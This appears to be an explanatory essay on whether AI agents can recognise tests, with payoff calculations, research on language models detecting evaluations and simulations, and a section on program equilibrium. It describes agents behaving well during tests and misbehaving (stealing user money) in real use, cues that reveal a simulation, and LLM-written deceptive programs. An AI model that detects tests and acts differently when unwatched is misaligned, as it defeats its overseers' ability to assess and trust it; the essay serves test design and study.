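*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) uses a small example to show how much depends on whether an agent can recognise a test. The agent can invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user tests the agent once and dismisses it if it steals. An agent that recognises the test invests during it, steals afterwards and gets 3.

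An agent that can't recognise the test has to steal with the same probability *p* both times. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then earns (1 − *p*) + 3*p*, so its average payoff is

(1 − *p*)·(1 + 2*p*)

This is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. A single test therefore reduces the agent's best rate of stealing from 100 to 25 percent.

More tests reduce misbehaviour further. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that runs 1,000 tests before using an AI for 10,000 real tasks. If the AI can't recognise the tests and gains only from misbehaving in real use, it does best by misbehaving about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, after which it misbehaves about ten times in real use. If a trading agent has a maximum order size, its owner could estimate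 the cost of ten bad trades.

Tests can become useless even if an agent can recognise only some real tasks. Suppose a real trade sometimes includes a bank's signed confirmation, which the tester can't forge. A dishonest agent can behave well until it sees one and misbehave only then, so it passes every test, however many are run. The signatures that protect an honest agent from an invented market can therefore also let a dishonest one recognise a real market. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the tests instead, using software that detected an emissions test and temporarily reduced the car's emissions.

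### How well language models spot a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether records of chats and computer tasks came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. None of the records came from a market built to fool a trading agent, so the scores may not carry over to trading.

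Because the models were answering a direct question, their answers don't show that they would notice a test unprompted or act differently because of it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that whether a model recognises a test and whether it changes its behaviour can vary partly independently. It also cites experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being in a test could increase its covert misbehaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

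Small mistakes can reveal to an agent that it is in a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), language-model agents looked after a crew in a simulated habitat. Some noticed that equipment readings started at zero and that sensor clocks counted from the start of the simulation. One identified the simulation software from its sensor names and reporting style. After the researchers fixed these problems, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected one. A tester who builds an artificial market has to avoid similar clues, such as order numbers that start at 1.

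An agent's ability to spot tests can hurt its owner. If Bobble's AI could recognise Alice's sandbox, she would learn nothing from her test and would walk away from the deal. An honest Bobble would therefore want to show that its AI can't recognise a test, for instance by limiting its inputs to ones that Alice can reproduce. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that the AI also has to forget earlier tests. A rollback erases its memory of them. Finally, Alice needs proof, such as an attestation, that the program she tested is the one that will handle her money.

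### When both sides read the code

Alice can examine Bobble's program, but Bobble can't examine hers. In a program equilibrium, by contrast, each side submits a program that can read the other's code, and neither side would want to replace its own program. The simplest example is a pair of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld told Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that such programs are fragile because one extra space in the code makes them defect.

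Oesterheld uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. If both take, they get $1 each, and if both give, they get $3 each. A less fragile program would run the other player's program and copy its choice, but two such programs would keep running each other forever.

Oesterheld's solution is a program that gives immediately with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies it. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, when one program gives and all the others copy it. An opponent that always takes gets only $1.03 on average, so it would do better to give. A smaller probability makes the program harder to exploit but the chain longer. The program also gives to opponents that would have given anyway, which a purely selfish player would consider a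 waste.

Programs can also try to prove things about each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) compare a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If they can search for long enough proofs, two copies of the first program cooperate with each other and two copies of the second defect, even though the second sounds friendlier. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what two copies of the first program would do, around 95 percent answered incorrectly.

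Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that two suspicious programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists and they find it. The same reasoning produces a proof that two friendly programs defect.

The simplest way to find such a proof is to try every possible text in order, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Better search methods could help, but the other program still has to be simple enough to analyse, which rules out most agents built on neural networks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to interpret the other side's program approximately. This is more practical, but the interpretation can be wrong, unlike a valid proof. The other program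 may also be written to mislead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for such games, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

Reading each other's code also doesn't settle how the players share the gains. In Oesterheld's game, one player could submit a program that gives only 60 percent of the time if the other player always gives, and otherwise always takes. The other player would then average $1.80 by always giving, compared with $1 if both always take, and the first player would average $3.40. This is also an equilibrium, so the two sides still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

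Trading firms rarely publish their programs. Oesterheld explains that trading is usually close to zero-sum, so a firm that revealed how its program works would mainly help its competitors. Auctioneers risk less by being open, and some announce the exact algorithm that will choose the winner while the bidders keep their strategies private.
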